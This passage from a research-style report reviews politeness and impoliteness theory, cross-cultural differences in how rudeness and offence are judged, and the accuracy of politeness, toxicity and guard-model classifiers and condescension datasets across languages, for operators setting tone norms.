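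Yueguo Gu (1990) made a related argument about Chinese, in which a host who presses an invitation is being warm rather than intruding on the guest's freedom. Leech and Larina give a Chinese example in which the speaker tells a guest to come next time and not to say no, and they describe how a polite guest declines repeatedly before accepting.

Brown and Levinson have a partial answer. In a passage that Leech and Larina quote, they hold that the principles are largely universal but that their application "differs systematically across cultures and within cultures across subcultures, categories and groups". The values of D, P and R come from the culture, so the formula can give rank more weight in a society that cares a great deal about it. This accounts for disagreements about how large a threat is, but it does much less to explain the case of Ide's student. Brown and Levinson can treat honorifics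 as deference strategies that became part of the grammar, which might explain how the forms arose, but a speaker still has to use them when nobody's face is at stake.

Leech (2007), in *Politeness: Is there an East-West divide?*, replies with a broader account, a single "Grand Strategy of Politeness" in which a polite speaker places a high value on whatever relates to the other person and a low value on whatever relates to the speaker. The first tendency is stronger. This strategy covers the humble greeting, the honorific verb and the insistent host without appealing to personal territory. Using evidence from English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, Leech concludes that there is no East-West divide in politeness and that cultures differ only in their settings on shared scales.

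Leech and Larina name five such scales. Three are close to Brown and Levinson's, and the other two are the strength of people's rights and obligations and the distinction between one's own group and outsiders. Obligation explains a good deal about politeness in service work. They write that in Russian, a customer can politely tell a waiter to bring the menu, using an imperative and "please", because bringing it is the waiter's job. British customers tend to ask "May I have the menu?" even though the waiter has the same obligation.

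Leech and Larina's Russian examples also suggest that East against West was the wrong way to frame the argument. An English host may add "please don't worry if you have other plans" to make refusing easy, which can sound insincere to a Russian guest. English hosts can be pushy too. One of Leech and Larina's English examples of generosity is a host who won't take no for an answer.

But Leech's strategy covers both the host who insists and the host who leaves room to refuse, so it doesn't predict which one a particular guest will prefer. Leech and Larina acknowledge that generosity and tact can conflict and that cultures resolve the conflict differently. An operator needs to know how its own users resolve it, and the claim of "no divide" helps little with that.

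The Japanese case has also become less clear-cut. Pizziconi (2003), in *Re-examining politeness, face and the Japanese language*, accepts several of the critics' points, including that Brown and Levinson make too much of negative politeness, but concludes that politeness, even in Japanese, is easier to see in the strategic use of polite devices than in any fixed meaning of the honorifics. If so, a classifier can't simply count honorifics. A Japanese verb ending carries more information about the relationship than an English one does, but only about the relationship the writer has assumed. The text still doesn't show whether that assumption suits the reader.

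Everyone in this dispute accepts that hearers in different places can judge the same act differently, and for a tone norm that matters more than the dispute itself. Researchers have measured some of those differences.

### Politeness as something people argue about

From the 1990s onward, another group of critics questioned the concept of politeness itself. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, attributes the lack of an agreed definition to a constant tension between what is universal and what belongs to a particular language. Gino Eelen (2001) and Richard Watts (2003) argued that it was a mistake to seek a definition that analysts could apply to sentences, because "polite" is an evaluation that participants make, and often dispute, in a particular situation. Brown and Levinson worked from isolated utterances and concentrated on the speaker's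 plan, while the discursive critics, as linguists call them, study what participants themselves treat as polite or rude and who gets to decide.

Locher and Watts use the term relational work for everything people do to negotiate their relationships while communicating. It includes both rude and polite behaviour, and on their account any message involves some of it. The blunt request on the forum involves relational work too, even if its author was thinking only about step 3.

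In *English Politeness and Class*, Mills asks whether it is possible to describe "English politeness" as a whole. As the title suggests, class makes this difficult, because such a description may cover only how some of the English are polite. Similarly, an operator who writes "keep it professional" may have the manners of one class in mind without noticing.

On the discursive view, rudeness is a judgment that people contest, so annotators can disagree without any of them being inaccurate. Stack Overflow's staff, for example, differed widely when they rated comments. If rudeness were a property of sentences, averaging their labels would bring the operator closer to the truth, but on the discursive view it only produces the average opinion of those particular raters. Better instructions would reduce some of the disagreement, because raters also misread comments and get tired, but they wouldn't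 remove all of it.

Leech and Larina object to complete relativism because it would be meaningless to apply the word "politeness" to different cultures if they shared no common pattern. That seems right, and it limits the discursive critique. Few forum users would dispute that "you idiot", sent in anger to a stranger, is rude. The critique is strongest for curt, teasing or over-helpful messages, where tone norms are hardest to apply. It is also much more useful for explaining why people disagree than for helping an operator decide which single label the classifier should return.

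### Rudeness in its own right

Brown and Levinson studied how people soften threats to face and said little about people who attack it. Jonathan Culpeper, whose definition of impoliteness this report follows, addressed such attacks in the 1990s by reversing their strategies. A speaker can attack face directly when it clearly matters. Positive impoliteness, such as name-calling or excluding someone, damages the hearer's wish to be liked. Negative impoliteness, which for Culpeper includes scorn and condescension, damages the hearer's wish to be free of imposition. A speaker can also be sarcastic, using polite forms that are obviously insincere, or can withhold politeness where the hearer expects it, for example by not thanking someone for a present.

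Withheld politeness is a particular problem for a classifier because it consists of missing words. Whether the missing "please" and thanks in the blunt request count as withholding depends on whether the helper expected them, and a customer in the middle of an outage may be excused for leaving them out. Leech and Larina add that in India, China or Korea, thanking close friends or family can offend because it signals distance.

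Leech and Larina think that a single theory has to cover both politeness and rudeness, because on their account people are impolite when they break the constraints that polite speakers follow. Culpeper came to think that impoliteness isn't simply the reverse of politeness and needs its own evidence, especially about how ordinary people use and react to it. The put-down supports Culpeper's view. It uses many softeners ("No worries", "can be", "Maybe") and observes most of the constraints on wording, but it offends because it assumes that the woman has no technical background.

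The put-down also shows why intention is a poor test of rudeness. Its writer may have meant it kindly. If so, an operator who flags only deliberate rudeness would have to leave it up, and a classifier can't observe intentions anyway. Culpeper's early work defined impoliteness largely by the speaker's intention to attack, but the later definition rests on how people judge the behaviour. The setting matters too. Culpeper also studied activities in which attacks on face are normal, such as army training, and friends use mock impoliteness as a sign of closeness.

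### From theory to classifiers

*A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, published by Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues in 2013, brought the theory into computing. The researchers collected requests that Wikipedia and Stack Exchange users had made to one another and had annotators rate how polite each one was. The resulting Stanford Politeness Corpus became the standard training material for politeness classifiers. The paper also turned Brown and Levinson's strategies into features that software could count, such as thanks, apologies, hedges ("I think", "maybe") and indirect phrasing ("could you"). A classifier using these features came close to human performance in telling polite requests from impolite ones, but the test included only requests from the two ends of the ratings, not the ambiguous middle.

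Annotators tended to give high ratings to requests with "please" in the middle and low ratings to requests that opened with it, which can sound like orders. The classifier's scores also showed that Wikipedia editors who went on to win election as administrators had been more polite than those who lost, and that they became less polite after winning. The formula predicts this drop, because the winners' new power reduces P in most of their conversations. But the annotators rated the requests without knowing the relationship between the two people, so their labels record something close to Leech's absolute politeness. A classifier trained on those labels learns that scale and applies it even to messages between old friends.

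Current language models need no hand-built features, but they seem to share the weakness. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) had models perform seven expert tasks and explain their answers. One task was to rate the politeness of a conversation snippet from 1 to 5. An evaluator model, GPT-5-mini, then broke each explanation into claims and scored them against a list of politeness cues that psychologists had checked. The experts reviewed a sample of these scores.

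The evaluator and the experts both gave full credit when an explanation pointed to explicit cues such as "please" or "thank you". But the evaluator gave too much credit for hedges and modal phrases such as "I think", "maybe" and "could you", which did not always convey politeness. It also gave full marks to a claim that "we" expressed solidarity, where the experts gave only partial credit because the "we" referred to an institution. The check covered only 10 to 20 examples per task, and the experts were grading the evaluator's treatment of explanations, not the flags of a tone classifier. Still, a tone classifier with the same tendency would wrongly count the put-down's "Maybe" in the writer's favour.

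The models' politeness ratings were only moderately accurate. Across six models and four ways of prompting them, the mean squared error ran from about 0.67 to 1.06, so ratings were typically off by 0.8 to 1 point on a five-point scale. The explanations looked much better than the ratings. GPT-5-mini's explanations scored 0.875 out of 1 for agreement with expert criteria, even though its ratings were off by about a full point. Across the seven tasks, Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between accurate answers and expert-sounding explanations. An operator who audits a classifier by reading its explanations could therefore trust it too much. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

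Models also hedge in what they write. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, used scenarios in which someone asks for an opinion on, for example, their presentation. Each scenario states the speaker's true opinion, from 0 to 3 hearts, and whether the speaker wants to be informative, kind or both. In a multiple-choice version, the large models resembled people in many respects. For example, when the performance was poor and the speaker had both goals, they also preferred "It wasn't terrible" to "It was bad". When the only goal was to be informative, some models still softened the verdict, while people more often chose to be blunt.

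Zhao and Hawkins then asked 156 people and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, to write their own replies, and sorted these by Brown and Levinson's strategies. Both groups used more positive politeness as the verdict improved. People also used less negative politeness when the verdict was good, but the models reduced it much less, so even their praise included hedges and indirect phrasing. Zhao and Hawkins worry that readers will mistake hedged praise for weak approval.

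Yet human evaluators preferred the models' replies in 66% of comparisons. Zhao and Hawkins couldn't explain this preference by wording or strategies, which barely differed between the chosen and rejected replies. They suggest that evaluators may have skimmed the scenario and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. If so, the evaluators were judging absolute politeness, much as a text-only classifier does. An operator who tuned an assistant's tone on such votes would then be rewarding niceness whether or not it suited the situation.

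The strategy counts also call for some caution, because Zhao and Hawkins used two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to label the strategies and corrected the labels by hand where they saw a need. If those models read too much into hedges, as the evaluator in *T-FIX* did, any mistakes left after the correction would have inflated the count of negative politeness most in the replies with the most hedges, which were the ones written by language models.

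## Whether judgments of rudeness hold across cultures and languages

The customer who bluntly wrote "Your guide is wrong" on the forum learned English as an adult. A native speaker in the same mood, with the same broken installation, might have written "I think step 3 may be out of date. Could you check it?" In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas introduced the term "pragmatic failure" for cases like this, where a hearer doesn't understand what the speaker means by what they say.

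Thomas distinguished two kinds of misunderstanding about politeness. Pragmalinguistic failures come from wording. When someone asks whether a restaurant is good, a Russian speaker may answer "Of course", because the Russian equivalent is a friendly yes. To an English speaker, it can imply that the question was stupid. Sociopragmatic failures come from different views of the situation, such as how big a favour the speaker is asking or what people owe each other. A customer who thinks that correcting a guide is the helper's job sees no reason to say "please", however good their English is.

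Thomas also observed that native speakers tend to attribute a foreigner's grammatical mistakes to limited English, but pragmatic ones to bad manners. Non-native customers with nearly perfect grammar are therefore the most likely to be misjudged as rude, because nothing in their messages suggests limited English. Thomas (1984), in *Cross-cultural discourse as 'unequal encounter'*, adds that non-native speakers can sound domineering to English-speaking equals partly because they unintentionally use features of language that native speakers associate with encounters between people of unequal rank.

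A classifier trained on native speakers' ratings will probably learn their reactions to blunt requests. Flagging such a request may be correct if the operator defines "rude" as whatever most native readers find rude, but it is a false positive if the operator wants to stop disrespect and the writer meant none.

### How directly people ask

In the 1980s Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper led the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project (CCSARP), which compared requests and apologies across languages. Students filled in the missing line in short written dialogues. In one dialogue, a student wants a flatmate to clean up the mess the flatmate left in the kitchen. Coders placed each request on a nine-step scale of directness, from plain imperatives, through conventional questions such as "Could you clean up the kitchen?", to hints about the state of the room.

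A 1989 study compared requests that students in five language groups wrote in response to the same situations on a questionnaire. About 40% of the requests by speakers of Argentinian Spanish were direct, compared with about a third for Hebrew and about 10% for Australian English, with German and Canadian French between those two. Conventional questions, such as "Could you...?", were the most common choice in all five groups. A classifier that treated every direct request as rude would flag the Argentinian requests about four times as often as the Australian ones. The students wrote in their own languages, so the figures don't measure how often people carry these habits into English. Students may also write more or less carefully on a questionnaire than they would speak in the same situation.

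Directness is also a poor measure of politeness within a single language. Blum-Kulka (1987) asked native speakers of Hebrew and of English to rate requests for directness and politeness. Both groups rated hints as the most indirect requests but conventional questions as more polite. One explanation is that a hint makes the hearer work out what the speaker wants.

Cultures also differ in how much people adjust their wording to the relationship. Brown and Levinson's formula predicts more politeness toward people who are powerful or distant. Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-Nam Yang found this pattern among both Americans and Koreans in the early 1990s, but power and distance affected the Koreans' wording more. Ambady, Koo and colleagues (1996) likewise found that both Americans and Koreans were warmer toward peers and more circumspect toward superiors. In *Politeness in power-asymmetrical e-mail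 requests of Korean and American corporate employees* (2017), which used simulated workplace e-mails, power outweighed familiarity more for the Korean employees than for the Americans. A Korean and an American contractor would probably both soften "Close this ticket today" for the head of engineering, but the Korean would probably soften it more.

In *The Perceived Value of Direct and Indirect Influence Strategies* (1993), American, Japanese and Korean students all named direct strategies as their first choice for influencing someone and indirect ones as a last resort. The Japanese and Korean students were less confrontational in their approach, but the three groups were more alike than different, so it would be a mistake to conclude that East Asians are simply indirect.

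### "Quite" and "very" in two kinds of English

People who share a language can still read the same word differently. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, compared how British and American readers interpret "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" and "extremely". In the first of three small experiments, 23 British and 26 American participants read short scenes. In one, Amy thanks Lisa for tips on baking bread and says "You've been very helpful." Participants marked how helpful Amy found the tips, on a scale from minimally to maximally helpful. They also rated the plain version, "You've been helpful", so the researchers could measure how far each intensifier moved the rating.

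Some people use the ends of a scale more than others, so the researchers expressed each change in rating in standard deviations of that person's own ratings. Compared with the plain version, "quite" left British ratings 0.28 standard deviations lower than American ones (p = 0.023), and "very" left them 0.28 higher (p = 0.032). The other three words showed no reliable difference. With five words tested, neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, so the later experiments are important for checking them.

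British and American readings of "quite" differed only with negative words such as "boring" and "difficult", which are the ones that matter for a tone norm. If a British customer writes "Your guide is quite confusing", a British helper may read it as a mild complaint and an American helper as a stronger one.

Politeness might explain this gap, perhaps because British readers expect speakers to soften what they say and adjust for it. The second experiment, with 39 participants, replaced the conversation with a narrator, who reported that the tips were very helpful and that Amy thanked Lisa, so nobody had a listener to please. The gap for "very" closed, but the gap for "quite" remained, which suggests that "quite" means something different in the two countries. In the third experiment, 40 participants rated how polite Amy was being. These ratings helped to predict how people in general read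 the intensifiers, but politeness ratings from each country did not explain the gap between the countries (p = 0.60).

Machino and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model of a speaker choosing words. The speaker prefers the utterance with the highest utility:

utility = a × informativeness + b × kindness − cost

The weights a and b measure how much the speaker cares about being informative and being kind, and the cost is the effort of adding a word. Informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that a listener who takes the words literally would identify the true degree.

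Suppose the tips deserve 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, "helpful" literally covers 3 to 5, and "very helpful" covers 4 and 5. The literal listener then picks 5 with probability 1/3 after "helpful" and 1/2 after "very helpful". The logarithms are −1.10 and −0.69, so "very" adds 0.41 to informativeness. If a is 1 and kindness plays no part, adding "very" is worthwhile as long as the penalty for the extra word is less than 0.41. The model's reader infers which degree of helpfulness best explains why the speaker added the word. If British and American readers differ in a, b, the penalty or the range each word covers, they will read the same sentence differently.

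The researchers compared nine versions of the model that allowed different parameters to vary by country. The best version depended on which of two common scores for choosing between models, AIC or BIC, was used. Both scores measure how badly a model fits the data and add a penalty for each adjustable parameter, so lower is better. AIC adds 2 per parameter, and BIC adds the logarithm of the number of observations, which is about 8 here. The version in which everything could vary by country has 30 parameters, against 17 for the version in which only the meaning of "quite" could vary. The larger version fits better by 64 points, but its 13 extra parameters add 26 points under AIC and about 106 under BIC, so it scores better than the smaller version on AIC and worse on BIC.

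Machino and colleagues favour the larger model and conclude that the countries differ both in the meanings of words and in the weight on informativeness and cost. Only the difference in "quite" appears in both winning models, and 49 people are too few to settle the rest. Removing the kindness term barely worsened the fit. The researchers suggest that their politeness ratings may have been a poor measure of kindness, or that using a single norm per country hid differences between regions and classes.

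### Offence by country

Rating how offensive a comment is comes closer to what the annotators of a tone classifier do. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". All participants reported reading and writing English well. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each of the 4,554 comments.

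*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same project, reports average offensiveness ratings by region and country. On a scale starting at 0, regional averages ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in the region that includes China to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. Averages varied more between countries. They were above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina, and below 0.6 in China. The age of the Chinese participants may partly explain China's low average, since more than two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, an unusually high share.

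These differences are real but much smaller than the differences between individuals. The largest regional gap, 0.39 points, is about 0.3 of a standard deviation of the ratings. Differences between individual participants accounted for 39.5% of the variance, countries for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%. An annotator's location is therefore a poor predictor of how they will rate a message, and an operator who recruits one annotator per country will mostly measure differences between those individuals.

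Half of the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive", similar to a tone norm, that included profanity and strongly impolite or rude language meant to insult someone. Judgments differed less across regions with this definition than without it, but still significantly. So a written definition seems to help somewhat, though operators shouldn't expect it to produce the same judgments everywhere.

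Agreement was poor both within regions (0.09 to 0.14 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) and between them (about 0.1). The researchers drew half of the comments from those that earlier annotators disagreed about, so agreement on ordinary forum messages should be higher. Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned religious groups, gender or sexual orientation, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about the subject rather than the tone.

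Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the region that includes China. The comments came from English-language websites, so one would expect the opposite. Perhaps some participants elsewhere guessed when they were unsure.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, looked for the same kind of disagreement within the English-speaking world. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 English posts. Five people from each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) judged whether each post was hate speech, and each country's majority vote became its label. All five labels matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Labels matched most often between Australia and Britain (83.7%)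 and least often between Singapore and South Africa (74.0%).

Some of the disagreement between countries comes from which raters happened to be chosen. When Lee and colleagues drew two groups of five raters at random from all 25, the groups' majority labels matched on about 81% of posts, compared with 78.8% for the average pair of countries. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was about 7 percentage points lower than between the random groups, a gap far larger than chance would produce. Lee and colleagues recruited the Singaporean raters through a different platform from the others, which may explain part of that gap.

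The researchers examined 400 of the disputed posts and assigned each dispute a likely reason. Sarcasm was the most common, followed by raters' personal views on divisive topics and swearing. Sarcasm and swearing matter directly for tone norms. A swear word can be mild in one English-speaking country and serious in another, and readers who don't know the local reference in a sarcastic remark may take it literally.

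Telling a classifier where its users live may not bring its judgments closer to theirs. Lee and colleagues tested this with a 2023 version of GPT-4. With no country in the prompt, it matched the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean labels 74.7% of the time. When the prompt asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", it matched the Singaporean labels slightly less often, at 73.3%. Current models may have more information about Singapore, but an operator would have to test whether naming a country brings decisions closer to local judgments. Describing the local norms in the prompt might have worked better, but Lee and colleagues did not try it.

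### Politeness classifiers outside English

The Stanford Politeness Corpus contains only English requests. In *TyDiP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) fine-tuned a multilingual language model on 1,926 of its requests and tested how well the model classifies politeness in Hindi, Korean, Spanish, Tamil, French, Vietnamese, Russian, Afrikaans and Hungarian. They collected 500 requests per language from Wikipedia editors' talk pages, and three native speakers rated the politeness of each.

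The classifier was right 89% of the time in English and averaged 81% in the nine other languages, ranging from 67% in Russian to 87% in Hindi. Guessing would give 50%. As in the English study, the test left out requests that were middling in politeness. Native speakers agreed with one another about 90% of the time, and in six languages the classifier fell short of them by 10 points or more.

The way raters were screened may also have made the classifier look more accurate than it is. Srinivasan and Choi picked requests that the English-trained model had confidently rated very polite or very impolite, and they dropped people whose ratings differed a lot from the model's. This presumably removed careless workers, but it could also have removed careful ones whose idea of politeness was less English. The remaining raters would then agree with the model more than other people in their countries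 do.

The Korean raters agreed with one another more than the raters in any other language, but the classifier got only 78% of the Korean requests right. Korean marks politeness in its verb endings, and English training data contains nothing similar, which may be why the task was easy for native speakers but hard for the model. Translating the requests into English first lowered accuracy in Korean to 75%, as one would expect if the translation drops the endings. Across all nine languages, translation made almost no difference to accuracy on average.

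Some English politeness strategies had similar effects in other languages. "Please" was associated with higher politeness ratings in every language except Spanish. Opening with a greeting was associated with slightly lower ratings in English but higher ones in Korean and Tamil. Srinivasan and Choi found the equivalents of English words automatically and caution that some of the exceptions may be translation errors.

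They also found that politeness is different from formality, although a rule such as "keep it professional" seems to treat them as the same. In about 80% of cases, their classifier gave the informal and formal versions of the same English sentence the same politeness label. For example, "Why do they attempt to sound British?" is formal but impolite. The formal version scored as somewhat more polite about 70% of the time, but the difference was usually too small to change the label.

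The raters in *TyDiP* judged requests in both English and their own language. In eight of the nine languages, they agreed with one another more about the requests in their own language. An operator who hires fluent non-native speakers to label English messages should therefore expect noisier labels, even if the labelers are careful.

A sentence can sound polite and still be wrong for the situation. In *taarof*, an Iranian system of ritual courtesy, people offer things they may not expect others to accept and refuse things they may want. When a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying, not thank the driver warmly and get out. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents 450 scenes, 70% of which call for taarof. The researchers asked five language models to play one of the parts, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the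 researchers' written expectation. GPT-4 matched human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50.

When a scene called for taarof, a Persian form of ritual politeness, the models responded appropriately 34% to 42% of the time, which was close to or below the 42.3% rate for non-Iranians. Heritage speakers of Persian did so 60.0% of the time and native speakers 81.8%. When taarof was out of place, the models responded appropriately 76% to 93% of the time.

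The researchers ran the replies from one of these models, Llama 3, through Polite Guard, an open-source politeness classifier. The classifier rated 84.5% of the replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. Most of the replies that failed were politely worded but inappropriate, for example because they accepted an offer immediately. A tone classifier that checks for courteous wording would pass nearly all of these.

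Testing in English understated how well the models could follow taarof. When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. An operator with Iranian customers might therefore get more polite replies from an assistant that works in Persian than from one given English instructions about Iranian etiquette. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better in both languages.

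### Eleven languages and stronger classifiers

Current classifiers have learned from far more languages than the classifier in *TyDiP*, and their developers often advertise coverage of dozens. In October 2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston) tested five open systems in English, Mandarin, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, German, Portuguese, French, Polish, Arabic and romanized Hindi. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity scorer and three guard models: Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in two sizes (0.6 and 8 billion parameters) and PolyGuard (7 billion).

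The test cases came from public suites that native speakers had written or checked. Some express hatred of a group without slurs, swearing or open insults. Others are harmless but look hateful, for instance because they quote a hateful remark to reject it. Like the forum's put-down, the hateful cases sound mild, and like its tease, the harmless ones contain alarming words.

The researchers measured each system's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen hateful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they calculated the average accuracy of individual native speakers on the two kinds of case. The system did reliably worse than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the standard was low because the native speakers had called 55%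 of the harmless cases hateful.

The larger guard models performed better on average than the small one, but less evenly across languages. In nine languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for each of the larger models. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54, although PolyGuard's training languages include both Arabic and Hindi. The gap in AUC between the best and worst languages grew from 0.20 for the small model to 0.29 for the larger Qwen3Guard and 0.33 for PolyGuard. Native speakers did not have similar difficulty, with an accuracy of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi.

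PolyGuard wrongly flagged 69% of the harmless cases in Arabic, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones, more than in any language except Hindi. The word list never flagged anything in romanised Hindi, because its Hindi entries are in a different script, so it had no false positives there but missed every hateful case. An operator who looked only at false positives would conclude that it worked best for Hindi speakers.

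Sabadin and Harding run Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises it. The paper argues that existing systems judge harm by vocabulary instead of by what a message does, a conclusion that could benefit Tuteliq, which takes a different approach. The test cases, code and systems' outputs are public, so readers can check the results, and the researchers didn't test any Tuteliq product. The paper's explanation for the results is less certain. A system could do worse than native speakers because it relies on vocabulary or because it doesn't understand romanised Hindi well enough to judge the messages. The study also used the guard models outside their intended task of checking users' requests to a chatbot.

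The bigger limit for tone norms is that the test measures hate, not manners. Its error rates can't be converted into rates for rudeness, so it doesn't show how often any system would wrongly flag a blunt Arabic request. Still, these five systems seem unlikely to do well on condescension in Arabic, because a put-down to a server administrator lacks the group name that usually helps a classifier detect hateful remarks. The test included only open systems, so the largest commercial models may do better.

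### Carrying a rule into another language

If the forum's operator opens a Korean section and reuses the English rule, the ban on open insults is the part most likely to still work, because much of the offence in an insult such as "you idiot" comes from the words themselves. The evidence for this is indirect. The classifier in *TyDiP* could usually tell very polite requests from very impolite ones in languages where it had no politeness training, but none of these studies asked people in many countries about a plain insult to the person addressed. A ban on swear words is less likely to carry over, since even English-speaking countries disagree about them.

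An operator that extends a tone classifier from English to Korean needs a new standard for directness, because readers judge bluntness against what people around them usually write. Examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests should come from Korean threads, not from translations of English ones. "Quite good" is often weaker praise in British English than in American English, which suggests that even an operator that only expands from Britain to the United States should check how its classifier treats hedges.

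Forms of address are the hardest to carry over because the English rule doesn't cover them. A reply in the Korean section could contain no insults, swearing or blunt commands and still offend an older customer with a single verb ending. The operator would have to write that part of the rule from scratch, with people who know which endings the forum's customers expect from one another.

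## Why condescension is harder to label than insult

When a Korean speaker uses a verb ending to talk down to an older customer, the ending is visible in the text. English has no such endings, and an English speaker can talk down to someone in entirely courteous words. Condescending speakers rarely state their claim to superior knowledge or status, but imply it through what they assume the listener needs to hear.

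A helper on the forum might write, without being asked, "A log file is where the server records what it has been doing. You can open it in any text editor." A customer who set up a first server yesterday may be grateful, but one who has run servers for fifteen years will probably be annoyed, because the helper has publicly assumed that she doesn't know what a log file is.

Status matters as well as knowledge. Wang and Potts point out that a remark that is friendly between friends can sound highly condescending when a customer makes it to a store clerk. They add that condescension can include insincere praise and that people often condescend without realising it.

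Condescension depends much more on the reader than insult does, and it often lacks the offending word that lets a classifier detect an insult. In both English and Chinese collections, condescending passages have much lower toxicity scores than hate speech.

### Three collections with different meanings

A classifier trained on labelled examples learns whatever its annotators meant by "condescending". Researchers have built several English collections of such examples, and three of the best known label quite different things.

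TalkDown, which Wang and Potts built from Reddit discussions, covers condescension toward a conversation partner. They searched for replies that quoted part of a comment and contained a word related to condescension, then had crowd workers judge whether each case was condescending. Of 4,992 usable cases, 65% were. The first judgment in each case came from somebody in the discussion, who may have known things about the people involved that an outside annotator could not. But the method finds only condescension that somebody objected to. Wang and Potts drew most of their acceptable examples at random from exchanges without such an objection, so a put-down that its target ignored would count as acceptable.

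*Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) studied pitying or superior talk about vulnerable groups. Its definition of condescension excludes openly offensive text. The dataset contains 10,637 paragraphs from news stories in 20 countries, collected using search terms such as "homeless", "refugee" and "women". Examples of condescension include "They deserve another opportunity" and a fundraiser in which people fight homelessness by spending one night in a sleeping bag. The writers of such passages usually mean well and usually address someone other than the people they describe.

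The third collection, the Unhealthy Comments corpus, treats condescension as one of six attributes, alongside hostility, sarcasm and others. In *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020) took about 44,000 short comments from a Canadian newspaper's website. They told annotators that a condescending comment generally assumes an attitude of superiority and implies that other commenters are ignorant, childlike, naive or unintelligent. About 5.5% of the comments were labelled condescending, a higher share than for any of the other five attributes. One of them, quoted in *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations* (2021), begins "So, everyone who disagrees with her and YOU are fascists?" Many readers would call that sarcastic or angry, and it is not much like the explanation of log files.

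TalkDown is the closest match for the forum's rule, because the operator wants to stop people from talking down to one another. The Unhealthy Comments corpus also has a fitting definition, but its annotators saw each comment without the one it answered. *Don't Patronize Me!* would suit a charity that wants to check its newsletters. A classifier trained on it might flag a forum post about "helping poor families get online" but miss the put-down, which expresses no pity for a vulnerable group. None of the three datasets contains chatbot replies.

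### How far annotators agree

Two annotators with relevant training labelled every paragraph in *Don't Patronize Me!* as condescending, borderline or not condescending. They gave the same label to about 86% of the paragraphs, but their kappa was only 0.41, because most paragraphs were clearly not condescending and easy to agree on. When Pérez-Almendros and colleagues left out every paragraph that either annotator had called borderline, kappa rose to 0.61.

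That still leaves 590 paragraphs that one annotator called clearly condescending and the other called clearly not. A kappa of 0.61 implies that both chose "condescending" for about 525 paragraphs. So even without the borderline cases, they agreed on only about half of the paragraphs that at least one of them considered condescending.

TalkDown's annotators reached a similar figure, 0.593, but they could read the reply in which someone complained, and part of what they agreed on was presumably that there had been a complaint. The number of points on the rating scale also affects agreement. When Wang and Potts themselves rated 200 examples on a five-point scale, kappa was 0.613, and it rose to 0.732 when they merged the five points into three.

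Agreement was lower in the Unhealthy Comments corpus, where the same annotators judged both condescension and insults, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, and AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The third column shows how well a single annotator predicted the combined judgment of the others, and the last shows how well BERT, a 2018 language model, did after training on the corpus.

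| Attribute | Alpha | One annotator's AUC | BERT's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting, provoking or trolling | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Condescending or patronising | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Hostile | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Sarcastic | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

People agreed almost as poorly about insults as about condescension, which weakens the idea that condescension is much harder for people to judge. Agreement about insults was likely low partly because the question asked whether the writer *intended* to insult, provoke or troll, and intentions are hard to read. Annotators were probably also careless. They spent about 12 or 13 seconds on a comment, and they judged that one calling somebody "an ignorant" followed by a swear word was not needlessly hostile, which Price and colleagues call an obvious error. The gap is clearer for the classifier, whose AUC was 0.78 for condescension and 0.82 to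 0.84 for insults and hostility.

The annotators also judged whether each comment belonged in a healthy conversation, and their answers were only weakly related to whether they found it condescending. A moderator can agree that a message is condescending and still see no reason to remove it, so an operator who wants such messages removed has to say so.

### Leaving out the hard cases

Dropping borderline cases makes both the annotators and the classifier look better. Suppose a test has 1,000 forum messages, of which 100 are borderline. The classifier gets 95% of the clear messages right and 55% of the borderline ones, which makes 910 correct answers and an error rate of 9%. Without the borderline messages, the reported error rate falls to 5%, even though the classifier hasn't changed and the forum's customers will keep writing borderline messages.

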